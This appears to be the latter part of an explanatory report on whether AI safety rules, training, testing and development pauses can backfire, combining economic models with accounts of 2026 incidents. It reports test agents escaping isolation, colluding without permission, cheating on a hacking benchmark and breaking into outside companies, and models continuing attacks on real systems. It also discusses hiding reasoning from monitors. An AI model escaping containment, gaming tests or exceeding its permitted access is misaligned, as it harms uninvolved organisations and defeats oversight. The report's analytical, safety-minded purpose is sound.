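| 0.3 from the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 from the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 from the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.4 from the developer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
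| 0.5 from the developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The specialist's minimum applies to the finished product, including the developer's contribution. In this example, the companies can meet a minimum of up to 2. If the minimum were higher, at least one of them would lose money and there would be no product.

Beyond these particular numbers, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak safety minimum makes the product less safe whenever costs rise with the square of effort and both companies get a share of the revenue. The harmful range is wider when the developer's share is larger. In a fuller version of the model, the companies invest in both safety and performance, and the result holds if, without a rule, they would have put some money into both. If they would have spent nothing on safety, a minimum can't make the product less safe.

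A very weak rule for the developer doesn't solve the problem. If the developer must reach 0.1 and the finished product 0.4, the developer does only the minimum and earns 0.19, still slightly more than before. It prefers to keep investing 0.25 only if its own minimum is at least about 0.11.

### Why both companies can gain from a stricter rule

The last row of the table illustrates the paper's more hopeful result. Both companies work twice as hard as they would without a rule, the product is twice as safe, and both earn more.

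The two companies could not have reached this outcome through a promise alone. If both agreed to invest 0.5 and the developer did so, the specialist, which moves last, would earn 0.25 by investing 0.5 but 0.3125 by investing only 0.25. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than it earns without any agreement. It can foresee this, so it doesn't invest 0.5. A legal minimum for both companies keeps the specialist from investing less, and Laufer and colleagues call it a commitment device.

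A minimum of 1 for the specialist alone would make the product just as safe, but the developer would take all the profit. Regulating both companies therefore affects how they split the profit as well as how safe the product is. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this result may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation. Companies can also have less admirable reasons, such as burdening smaller rivals.

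### Testing the assumptions

The model treats safety as a single number, so a unit of the specialist's work can replace a unit of the developer's. In practice, their work is less interchangeable. A firm that makes hospital software can add warnings and check the advice on doses, but it can't easily remove dangerous knowledge from an AI model that another firm trained. If the rule requires both kinds of protection, the developer has to do its part or lose the sale. But the developer may neglect its part, with no effect on the official score, if the rule measures only what the specialist can fix. The specialist can also make things worse, since adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this risk but don't include it in their model.

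The model also assumes that penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply. In the example, the specialist would earn slightly more by ignoring the minimum of 0.4 and stopping at 0.25. If the developer had done nothing, its half of the revenue would then drop to 0.125. The developer therefore expects to gain from doing nothing only if it thinks the specialist is more than 83% likely to comply. Doubts about enforcement could keep it investing, but if it wrongly expects the specialist to comply and does nothing, the product will be half as safe as before.

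In the example so far, lawsuits and a damaged reputation affect the developer only through lost revenue. Suppose it also loses 0.3 for each unit by which the product's safety falls short of 1. Without a rule, it would now invest 0.4, and the product would reach 0.65. A minimum of 0.4 no longer makes the product less safe. A minimum of 0.48 still lowers safety from 0.65 to 0.48, because the specialist's compliance also protects the developer from much of the liability. It would be better to hold the developer liable for its own negligence, whatever the specialist does later, than to make it share liability for the finished product.

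The companies might also renegotiate their shares once they know the rule. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares, and some rules still backfired under each of three standard models of bargaining. But renegotiation can reduce the problem. If the companies choose the split that maximises their combined profit, they can keep safety at 0.5 under a minimum of 0.4 by cutting the developer's share to just under 40%. The developer then spends so little on safety that stopping would save it less than the revenue it would lose. Under a minimum of 0.49, they would give the developer about 88%, and safety would fall only from 0.5 to 0.49.

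Most developers sell to many specialists, so a safety rule for one product can make others less safe. Suppose the developer in the example supplies a hospital firm and a law firm on the same terms. Without a rule, it invests 0.5, because its work now earns revenue from both firms, and both products reach 0.75. If a regulator sets a minimum of 0.7 for the hospital product only, the developer does best by cutting its investment to 0.25. The hospital product then falls to 0.7 and the legal product to 0.5. Most of the new risk falls on people the rule didn't cover, which Graham and Wiener would call a transfer.

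### A model in which the rule doesn't backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar chain and finds no backfiring. One company provides a model to several competing firms, which might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms bear the cost of such accidents, so they want a safer model even when no law requires one.

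In this model, a safety minimum below the level the firms would choose anyway has no effect, and a higher one never reduces anyone's investment in safety. Very strict rules can still do harm by causing the firms to stop using the AI model or the provider to leave the market.

Tsoy attributes the difference to his more detailed treatment of competition, bargaining and safety costs. The order of events seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on their shares before the developer invests, so the developer keeps its half however little it does. In Tsoy's, the provider invests first and then negotiates its fee. If it neglects safety, the travel agencies must spend more to make the chatbot compliant and will pay less for access, so the provider bears part of the cost of its neglect.

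This suggests that backfiring is more likely when a specialist is locked into a long contract than when it can renegotiate after seeing the model. But the provider in Tsoy's analysis may still invest too little, because its fees don't capture the full value of its safety work to the firms. His analysis is also limited because it assumes perfect enforcement and similar firms, covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, and assumes that safety work never makes the model less useful.

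### When developers spend a safety gain on capability

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer AI systems. In their model, competing developers can build more capable systems by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, but it also makes higher performance less dangerous to attempt, so developers may pursue it. Researchers have studied the same risk compensation in drivers, but AI developers also face pressure from rivals who may build a more capable system first.

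An invented example shows how a safety gain can disappear. Two developers each run a system with a capability of 100 and a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and the chance rises in proportion to capability. A new technique halves the risk at every level. If both developers leave their systems' capability unchanged, the risk for each falls to 1%. If both use the technique to double capability, the risk returns to 2%. If they can raise it only to 120, the risk is 1.2%.

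Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, concludes from this kind of limit that safety research may help most when developers care little about safety. These developers are already pushing performance as far as they can, so they can't use a safety gain to push it further. More cautious developers can, so a small advance may tempt them to take more risk. The group considers it highly unlikely that a safety advance would raise total risk in practice, since that result needs quite restrictive assumptions.

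Regulators can use this reasoning to choose between types of rule. If a law only requires companies to adopt a particular safety technique, they can respond by building riskier systems, as they might after a breakthrough. A law that caps the risk of the finished system prevents this, provided that regulators can measure the risk.

Safety and performance don't always conflict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that write out their reasoning before answering, which improves their performance and makes them easier for people to oversee. Developers would have less reason to resist a rule that favoured such designs, or to make up for lost performance elsewhere.

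### Subsidies and the price of computing power

Governments can also influence safety through the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race for a prize in which developers divide their computing power between safety and performance, and a disaster would hurt all of them.

Suppose that a developer quadruples the computing power it spends on both safety and performance. In one of the paper's standard cases, its performance doubles and its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(1 − θ), where θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. The odds improve by about 41% if θ is 0.5, stay the same if θ is 1, and halve if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, more expensive computing power promotes safety in this case only if θ is above 1. Nobody knows the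 value of θ for frontier AI systems, so a government can't use the paper's model to decide whether to make chips more expensive or cheaper.

Subsidies can also make AI less safe. In the model, a small subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often lowers overall safety, because it can intensify the race. A very large subsidy to a single developer raises safety, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can put its cheap computing power into safety. But that would also give one company enormous power over the technology, a drawback the model doesn't include.

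All these race models build on an older idea, that each company cuts safety to improve its chance of winning and so encourages the others to do the same. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a 2016 model of this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and people also responded to their opponent's last move. The experiment supports the basic psychology of the models, but its participants were not running AI companies and risked no real disaster.

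### Has any real rule had this effect?

Nobody has yet shown that a real AI rule made products less safe in the way Laufer and colleagues describe. They cite the EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI Act and a failed Californian bill, SB 1047, as legislation that distinguishes between developers and the companies that adapt or deploy their models. They don't claim that any of these backfired, and they use theory partly because testing each possible arrangement in practice would be "prohibitive".

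To show that a rule had made a product less safe, researchers would need to know that the product was safer than the legal minimum before the rule, that the developer then cut its own safety work, and that the specialist made up only part of the difference. Finding many products exactly at the minimum would not be enough, because some may have been less safe before. A single minimum for a whole industry could improve the weakest products while reducing the safety of some that had been slightly above it.

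Finding a fair comparison would also be hard. A developer often sells the same model in regulated and unregulated markets, so a cut in its safety work would affect both. Researchers could instead compare successive versions of the developer's model, testing each one before any specialist adapts it. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so researchers have until then to record how safe the models and the finished products are without them.

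Until such evidence exists, the backfiring model is most useful as a warning about how to write a rule. Curl and Rozenshtein's advice to find the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply is still sensible, but a regulator who puts the whole duty on that party should also ask what safety work the others will stop doing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a minimum safety standard can't backfire if it is set at or above the product's existing level of safety. A regulator who doesn't know that level could at least require developers to maintain the safety work they already do.

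## Can safety training and safety testing cause harm?

Much of a developer's safety work is teaching a model how to behave and testing what it can do, and both can cause harm. In one experiment, an instruction meant to make AI agents protect one another had the opposite effect. A model that obeys its owner more reliably will also obey a malicious owner. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into real organisations' computers.

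### An instruction that worked in English and failed in Japanese

A developer can train a model to behave safely, which changes its parameters, or give it an instruction before each conversation. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, another version of the *Alignment Backfire* paper, Fukui (2026) studied such an instruction. Fukui is a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders. Some of these patients learn to speak fluently about their victims' suffering without changing their behaviour, and Fukui suspected that language models might do something similar.

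In each simulation, ten AI agents played people living in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 rounds of conversation, the story moved from minor friction to sexual pressure, punishment of those who resisted and enforced silence. Some agents had an approximately 200-token instruction to refuse to take part in coercion and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui varied how many agents had this instruction and scored each group for "collective pathology". Sexual content and private thoughts raised the score, and protective remarks lowered it.

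The first study used 150 simulations with the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The scores are relative, so the useful comparison is between rows in the same column.

| Agents with the safety instruction | Average score in English | Average score in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 | −0.52 |
| 20% | 0.32 | −0.34 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 80% | −0.39 | 0.25 |
| All | −1.22 | 1.00 |

As more agents received the instruction, the score fell in English but rose in Japanese. The instruction produced more protective remarks in Japanese, but about 89% of these were appeals to group harmony, such as "let's support each other". In English the figure was 41%, and agents more often defended a particular person or tried to change the rules. Fukui argues that appeals to harmony let the coercion continue. But they were just as dominant in Japanese groups without the instruction, so the instruction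 can only have made an existing pattern more frequent.

A second study extended the experiment to 16 languages and 1,174 simulations. The instruction lowered the score in eight languages but not in the other eight. Dutch, Italian and French had the largest increases, so a culture of deference to the group is not an obvious explanation. The overall increase across the eight languages where the instruction failed was not statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that the instruction had no effect in those languages than that it caused harm.

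The measures are also open to question. The gap between the two sets of languages came from private thoughts. Software counted these by looking for text in brackets or between asterisks, but more of this text does not mean more coercion. Fukui also reports that "dissociation", a gap between what agents say and what they do, increased in 15 of the 16 languages. But the formula for dissociation gives a higher score when protective remarks become more common and sexual content becomes rarer. The instruction was meant to produce both changes, so it would appear to increase dissociation even if it worked perfectly.

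Fukui then tried to correct the problem by also instructing agents to address each other by name. Groups in which every agent had both instructions scored worse than groups with the safety instruction alone, in both English and Japanese. This is a warning to developers who respond to each failure by adding another line to a model's instructions.

The Japanese result did not appear in the other two models Fukui tested, GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model. The safety instruction was also always in English, so Llama may simply have handled it badly during Japanese conversations. Fukui acknowledges both limits, and that the experiments tested instructions rather than training. The results are a good reason for a company to test its safeguards in every language its customers use, but they don't show that safety training makes models dangerous.

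### Who controls a well-controlled model?

Safety training could have a serious side effect even if it worked perfectly. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that would do practically all intellectual work much better than people. A misaligned AGI would pursue goals its designers did not intend, and it might take power and resources from humanity because they help with almost any goal. An aligned AGI would do what the people in control of it wanted, so it would help them if they wanted to dominate everyone else.

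Alignment techniques could make AGI more useful to a would-be dictator. The argument assumes that a misaligned AGI would be a poor tool because it would not reliably follow a long plan, and that alignment techniques would remove this obstacle. Developers now train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without the training for harmlessness, a model would be as useful to a poisoner as to a doctor, and further training can cheaply undo that safeguard. People inside the company can also use the same techniques to give the model new goals. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, which describes a method in which a language model supplies the feedback for training, acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

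The tradeoff can be written as a simple sum. Let a be the chance that an AGI is aligned, t the chance of a catastrophe if it is misaligned, and u the chance of a catastrophe through misuse if it is aligned. The total risk is

(1 − a) × t + a × u

As an invented example, suppose t is 20% and u is 5%. Raising a from 50% to 90% cuts the total risk from 12.5% to 6.5%, even though the part due to misuse rises from 2.5% to 4.5%, so alignment research is well worth doing in this example. Once a is 90%, halving u would cut the total further, to about 4.3%, and that would require better control over the people who own the system. If u were higher than t, better alignment would increase the total risk.

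Some philosophers doubt that t is high. They argue that a misaligned AGI might achieve its goals better by some narrower means than by seizing power, which would have drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than humanity, and that such a system could do both. They regard their case as credible but not proven. If the sceptics are right, misuse becomes the larger part of the problem.

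Others hope to reduce u by choosing whose interests the AGI serves. If it served everyone's interests, it couldn't be misused against anyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this in principle, which is why they don't think alignment leads to misuse by definition. In practice, anyone who holds the model's parameters could retrain it to serve a smaller group.

Developers could design an AGI to resist misuse, and with its superior abilities it might usually succeed. But customers want an assistant that does what they ask. Many safety researchers also want systems that people can correct after release, and somebody could use that same access to redirect a system to a worse purpose. Partial alignment might avoid both misuse and takeover, for example if an AGI had goals too limited in time and scope to make taking over the world worthwhile. It might also lead to both, if people had enough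 control over the AGI to cause one disaster but not enough to prevent a takeover.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung prefer measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, such as making a model's behaviour stable under attack, having outsiders assess its risks before release, and easing the race between companies. They don't conclude that developers should give up on alignment. They also want safety tests to cover misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by ordinary users. They call their conclusion speculative, and they base it on how the techniques work rather than on recorded cases of alignment research helping criminals. Among current models, the argument is most convincing for open-weight ones.

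### How an OpenAI test harmed Hugging Face

Developers test a model's hacking ability before release to find out which safeguards it needs. They switch off some of the usual safeguards during the test, because a refusal shows little about how well the model can hack. The safety of the test then depends on keeping the model away from real computers.

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of the company's servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for its messaging platform. They also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also reached a customer of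 the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account on another, unnamed service. OpenAI's own customers lost no data. The test was supposed to help protect people from AI hacking, but it exposed organisations that had no part in it to that danger, which Graham and Wiener would call a risk transfer.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Stuck on problems that may have had no solution, the agents searched other companies' systems for answers. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but had read that the marking would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

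Training had encouraged this behaviour. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that the training had reinforced it. The company also believes that agents learned to cooperate without permission because it had trained models to work in teams. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents that communicated with one another when they should have been isolated. None of this training was safety training. Teamwork is a useful skill for AI agents, but these agents used it where OpenAI had tried to prevent it. A few agents refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

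OpenAI's staff missed several chances to prevent the damage. One team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue, Axios reports. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its security tests without understanding the full extent of the problem, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know the attack was happening. It linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

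CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded that this was a failure of alignment as much as of security. It was also a failure of management, since the staff on call in June let the test continue, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the agents had a shared message board. OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research says that the published version of their findings omits important information, and that the two groups did not check OpenAI's own report. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although it has little reason to invent embarrassing mistakes.

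OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly and paused some training. Software must now monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). After the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. That rule might have stopped the test in June. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible.

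### What Anthropic found in its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations, three in total. All six involved test environments run by Irregular, a company that helps AI developers evaluate their models. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that they were not.

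In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Its search led it to real computers instead.

| Model | Runs | Damage | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of an organisation's data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
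| An internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Six runs out of 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but a developer testing on this scale should still expect accidents. The review may not have found every incident. The earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. The security company that Mythos 5 harmed was not the model's target.

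Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had false information about where they were. This reasonably describes much of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system and never stopped for that reason. Anthropic also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal, whatever it believed about its surroundings. The newest model behaved best, but three isolated incidents can't show that newer models are generally more careful.

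A model's belief that it is being tested can therefore cause problems whether the belief is right or wrong. A model that mistakes the real world for a test may do damage it would otherwise have avoided. A model that correctly recognises a test may behave well only for that reason, in which case a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave after release. Developers make tests realistic partly so that the results hold outside the laboratory, but more realistic tests also make it harder for a model to recognise a real company when it encounters one. Anthropic's suggested remedy is to tell the model exactly which systems it may attack.

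The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It has promised closer monitoring, stricter checks on outside testing firms and more training against the behaviour Mythos 5 showed. It was also arranging for METR to review the incidents independently.

### Were the tests worth the damage?

Defenders of these tests can point out that they showed OpenAI that its models could cooperate to exploit weaknesses across several companies' systems. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, so organisations that might be attacked benefit from early warning. Anthropic would probably not have found its own incidents so soon if OpenAI had kept quiet, and the affected organisations could not have repaired a breach they didn't know about.

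But gaining this knowledge did not require the damage. OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission weeks before anyone at Hugging Face was affected. If they had stopped and investigated, they could have learned much of this without harming anyone else. Anthropic's tests were supposed to measure skill against fictional targets, so breaking into real companies added little to the result.

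Some safeguards would have defeated the purpose of the tests. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software. A developer that tested only this protected version would learn little about what the model could do without those protections, for example if someone stole it.

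Monitoring software can raise an alarm without making the model less capable. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, since the company improved the system after studying this incident. This kind of monitoring also works only while a model's written reasoning reflects what it is about to do. If a developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the model might learn to leave such reasoning out and still behave just as badly.

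Stopping safety tests prevents further accidents, but it also stops developers from finding dangers. Suppose, with invented figures, that one new model in 20 has a dangerous ability that tests would catch, and that releasing it without the right safeguards would cause $200 million of damage. Testing then prevents an average of $10 million of damage per model. If one round of tests in ten causes an accident that costs outsiders $5 million, accidents cost outsiders an average of $500,000 per round.

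| Choice | Expected damage per model |
|---|---|
| Test the model, then release it | $0.5 million |
| Suspend the tests and release it anyway | $10 million |
| Suspend the tests and delay the release | None until release, but people wait longer for the model |
| Test with containment that prevents nine accidents in ten, then release it | $0.05 million |

Suspending the tests is a bad choice in this example only if the developer releases the model anyway. If the developer also delays the release, the public goes without some of the model's benefits for a time but faces no added risk from dangers nobody has looked for. The loss from a suspension is hard to measure because nobody knows what the skipped tests would have revealed. Once tests resume, a developer could partly measure it by testing any models it released in the meantime and publishing the dangerous abilities it had missed.

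OpenAI's experience in early July also shows that restarting security tests too soon can cause harm. The model that did most of the damage was for internal research, so pausing the tests for a few more weeks would have delayed little that the public was waiting for. The same delay could be expensive for a model about to go on sale, and the company would feel more pressure to restart the tests or skip them.

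Halting tests by outside firms has another drawback. Anthropic uses firms such as Irregular because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone and give an independent view of its models. A developer that suspended only external tests would lose the people most likely to notice something it had overlooked. The incidents do show, however, that an outside firm's equipment needs the same protection as the developer's own.

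Curl and Rozenshtein's test of who can prevent a harm most cheaply points clearly to the developers and the firms they hire. Hugging Face could not have agreed to an experiment it knew nothing about, while OpenAI could have stopped it at any time. Making developers pay for damage caused by their tests would give them a strong reason to contain and monitor their agents. But this liability alone could discourage testing, because a developer would pay for every accident in a test but might never pay for a danger it failed to look for. Legislators who imposed it would therefore also need to require the tests.

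## Does pausing AI development reduce risk or move it?

Besides suspending its safety tests, a developer can stop training more capable models. Supporters of such a pause argue that AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to make it safe, and that competition keeps any one company from slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take control of computers across the whole internet.

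Suppose capability grows by 3 points a month and safeguards by 2, in invented units, so the gap widens by 1 point a month. If capability work stops for two months while safety work continues, safeguards gain 4 points. After the restart, the gap widens at the same rate as before, but developers reach each new level of capability with two more months of safety work done than they would have had without the pause. To stop the gap from widening, they would have to slow capability work permanently or speed up safety work.

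### From one postponed run to a legal ban

A company can postpone a single training run and continue its other work. A company-wide pause covers most work on the company's strongest models, perhaps including internal use. In a coordinated slowdown, rivals accept common limits so that none gains from another's caution. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A legal moratorium forbids the work for a fixed time or until developers meet certain conditions, and it binds even companies that would not have agreed to stop.

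Withholding a finished model from the public is different from pausing development. It keeps customers from misusing the model, but the developer can still use it internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a delayed release would not have prevented the attack.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No industry-wide pause followed. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, and he compares looking for such faults in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about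 laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to write rules and hire inspectors. Amodei counts time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down now.

### Would less careful rivals catch up?

Opponents of a pause by one company argue that it lets less careful rivals gain ground. This argument assumes that the rivals are close behind, don't pause too, and take less care. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up almost half of a three-month lead, but only about 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

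An invented example shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose only the first developer to build a certain powerful system matters, and the system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if a careful developer builds it and a 6% chance if a careless one does. Without a pause, the careful developer would certainly be first. A pause lets that developer halve its own risk to 1%, but the careless rival might overtake it. The pause lowers the total risk only if the chance of that is less than 20%.

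Supporters of a pause can reply that followers learn from the leader's models and may slow down when the leader does. Rivals may also be just as careful as the leader. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether other developers follow comparable standards. This is evidence that OpenAI lost something, but the risk to the public rose only if the business went to a less careful company.

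Coordination among developers is the more complete reply. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes a statement in which OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. These standards would remove much of the incentive to race, provided each company could check that the others were complying.

### Does progress jump when a pause ends?

Another objection is that chips and better methods accumulate during a pause, so developers make a sudden leap afterwards. People in the field call this an overhang. Its size depends on what the pause covers. Suppose developers' stock of chips doubles each year and better methods make each chip three times as useful.

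| What stops for a year | Effective computing power for the next large training run |
|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 6 times the previous run |
| Large training runs and research on methods | 2 times |
| Both of these and the purchase of chips | No increase |

If a pause stops only large training runs, developers end the year where they would have been anyway, but they get there in one jump, without the intermediate models whose faults might have warned them. A broader pause avoids most of that jump, though it costs more and is harder to enforce. Regulators could also make developers restart in small steps. The jump after a pause on large runs alone may be smaller than described here, because AI models now help with research and the missing models could not have contributed.

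In November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continued in the meantime. That is 5% to 7% of the six weeks, although he thinks the figure is slightly too low.

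UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei accepts that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. Anthropic's next model may therefore arrive weeks late, even if dangerous capabilities depend mainly on research that continued during the pause.

### Moving abroad or into secrecy

A moratorium in one country could send AI development to another, and a wider one could drive it into secrecy. Developers would need to find enough chips, electricity and skilled staff elsewhere, or hide what they were using. The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of linked chips, and few companies make the best ones. Small experiments are much easier to hide, and they can produce the better methods that lead to a jump in capabilities.

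Chinese companies have reportedly trained models in foreign data centres since the United States restricted chip sales, so developers do move work abroad in response to national rules. But the United States later extended its rules to some of those data centres, and a government could similarly enforce a moratorium on its own companies' work abroad. It would have much less power over foreign companies with their own chips.

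Secrecy can also grow without a legal ban. If a company stops releasing its strongest models but keeps improving them, outsiders learn less about the most advanced systems. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, independent experts with roughly the same access as employees, who would check safety practices and report incidents. They would make a company's promises easier to verify, but only if the company lets the evaluators in.

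### Lost research and late benefits

Safety researchers learn from the faults of real models, so a halt to new ones could slow their work too. How much depends on what they can still learn from current models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". His point addresses this concern well for faults that today's models already have, but less well for faults that appear only in more capable systems.

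The loss would be worse if a developer also stopped its own safety staff from using its best models. A developer can exempt safety research, but someone then has to decide what qualifies. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides this for itself. The decision is also hard because safety work and capability work overlap.

A pause also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people could die because of a long pause. But a pause that delayed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days would probably delay equally advanced medical research by only days too. Doctors and scientists could also keep using existing models during a pause in training.

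For longer pauses, the answer depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years unless a disaster ended them all at the start. A one-year pause gives up 2% of the total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about two percentage points. This calculation counts all 50 years equally, but a patient who dies during the pause gets none of the later benefits.

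### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 to avoid slowing its development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The policy reflects the worry that a careless rival could easily overtake a company that pauses without a lead. But if every company without a large lead reasons this way, none of them will pause, and the race that a pause was supposed to stop will continue. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. In June the blog dismissed it as "a pledge that never has to be kept". A conditional pledge does little by itself, though it gives lawmakers some reason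 to expect that the company would accept a rule that applied to every company.

### What OpenAI fixed during its pauses

iTnews' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security* reported that OpenAI slowed its training to improve security after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic also said in August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote on 19 August that the leading companies seemed "sort of paused", although they had no formal agreement.

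OpenAI's repairs that summer reduced the connections through which models in training might reach the internet, but left some in place for logging, authentication and measurement. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model escaped through a gap in the filtering on 20 September. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

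During this pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models with no internet access until it has adequate safeguards. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

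The search also helped other organisations, which is an ancillary benefit in Wiener's terms. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers then released corrected versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

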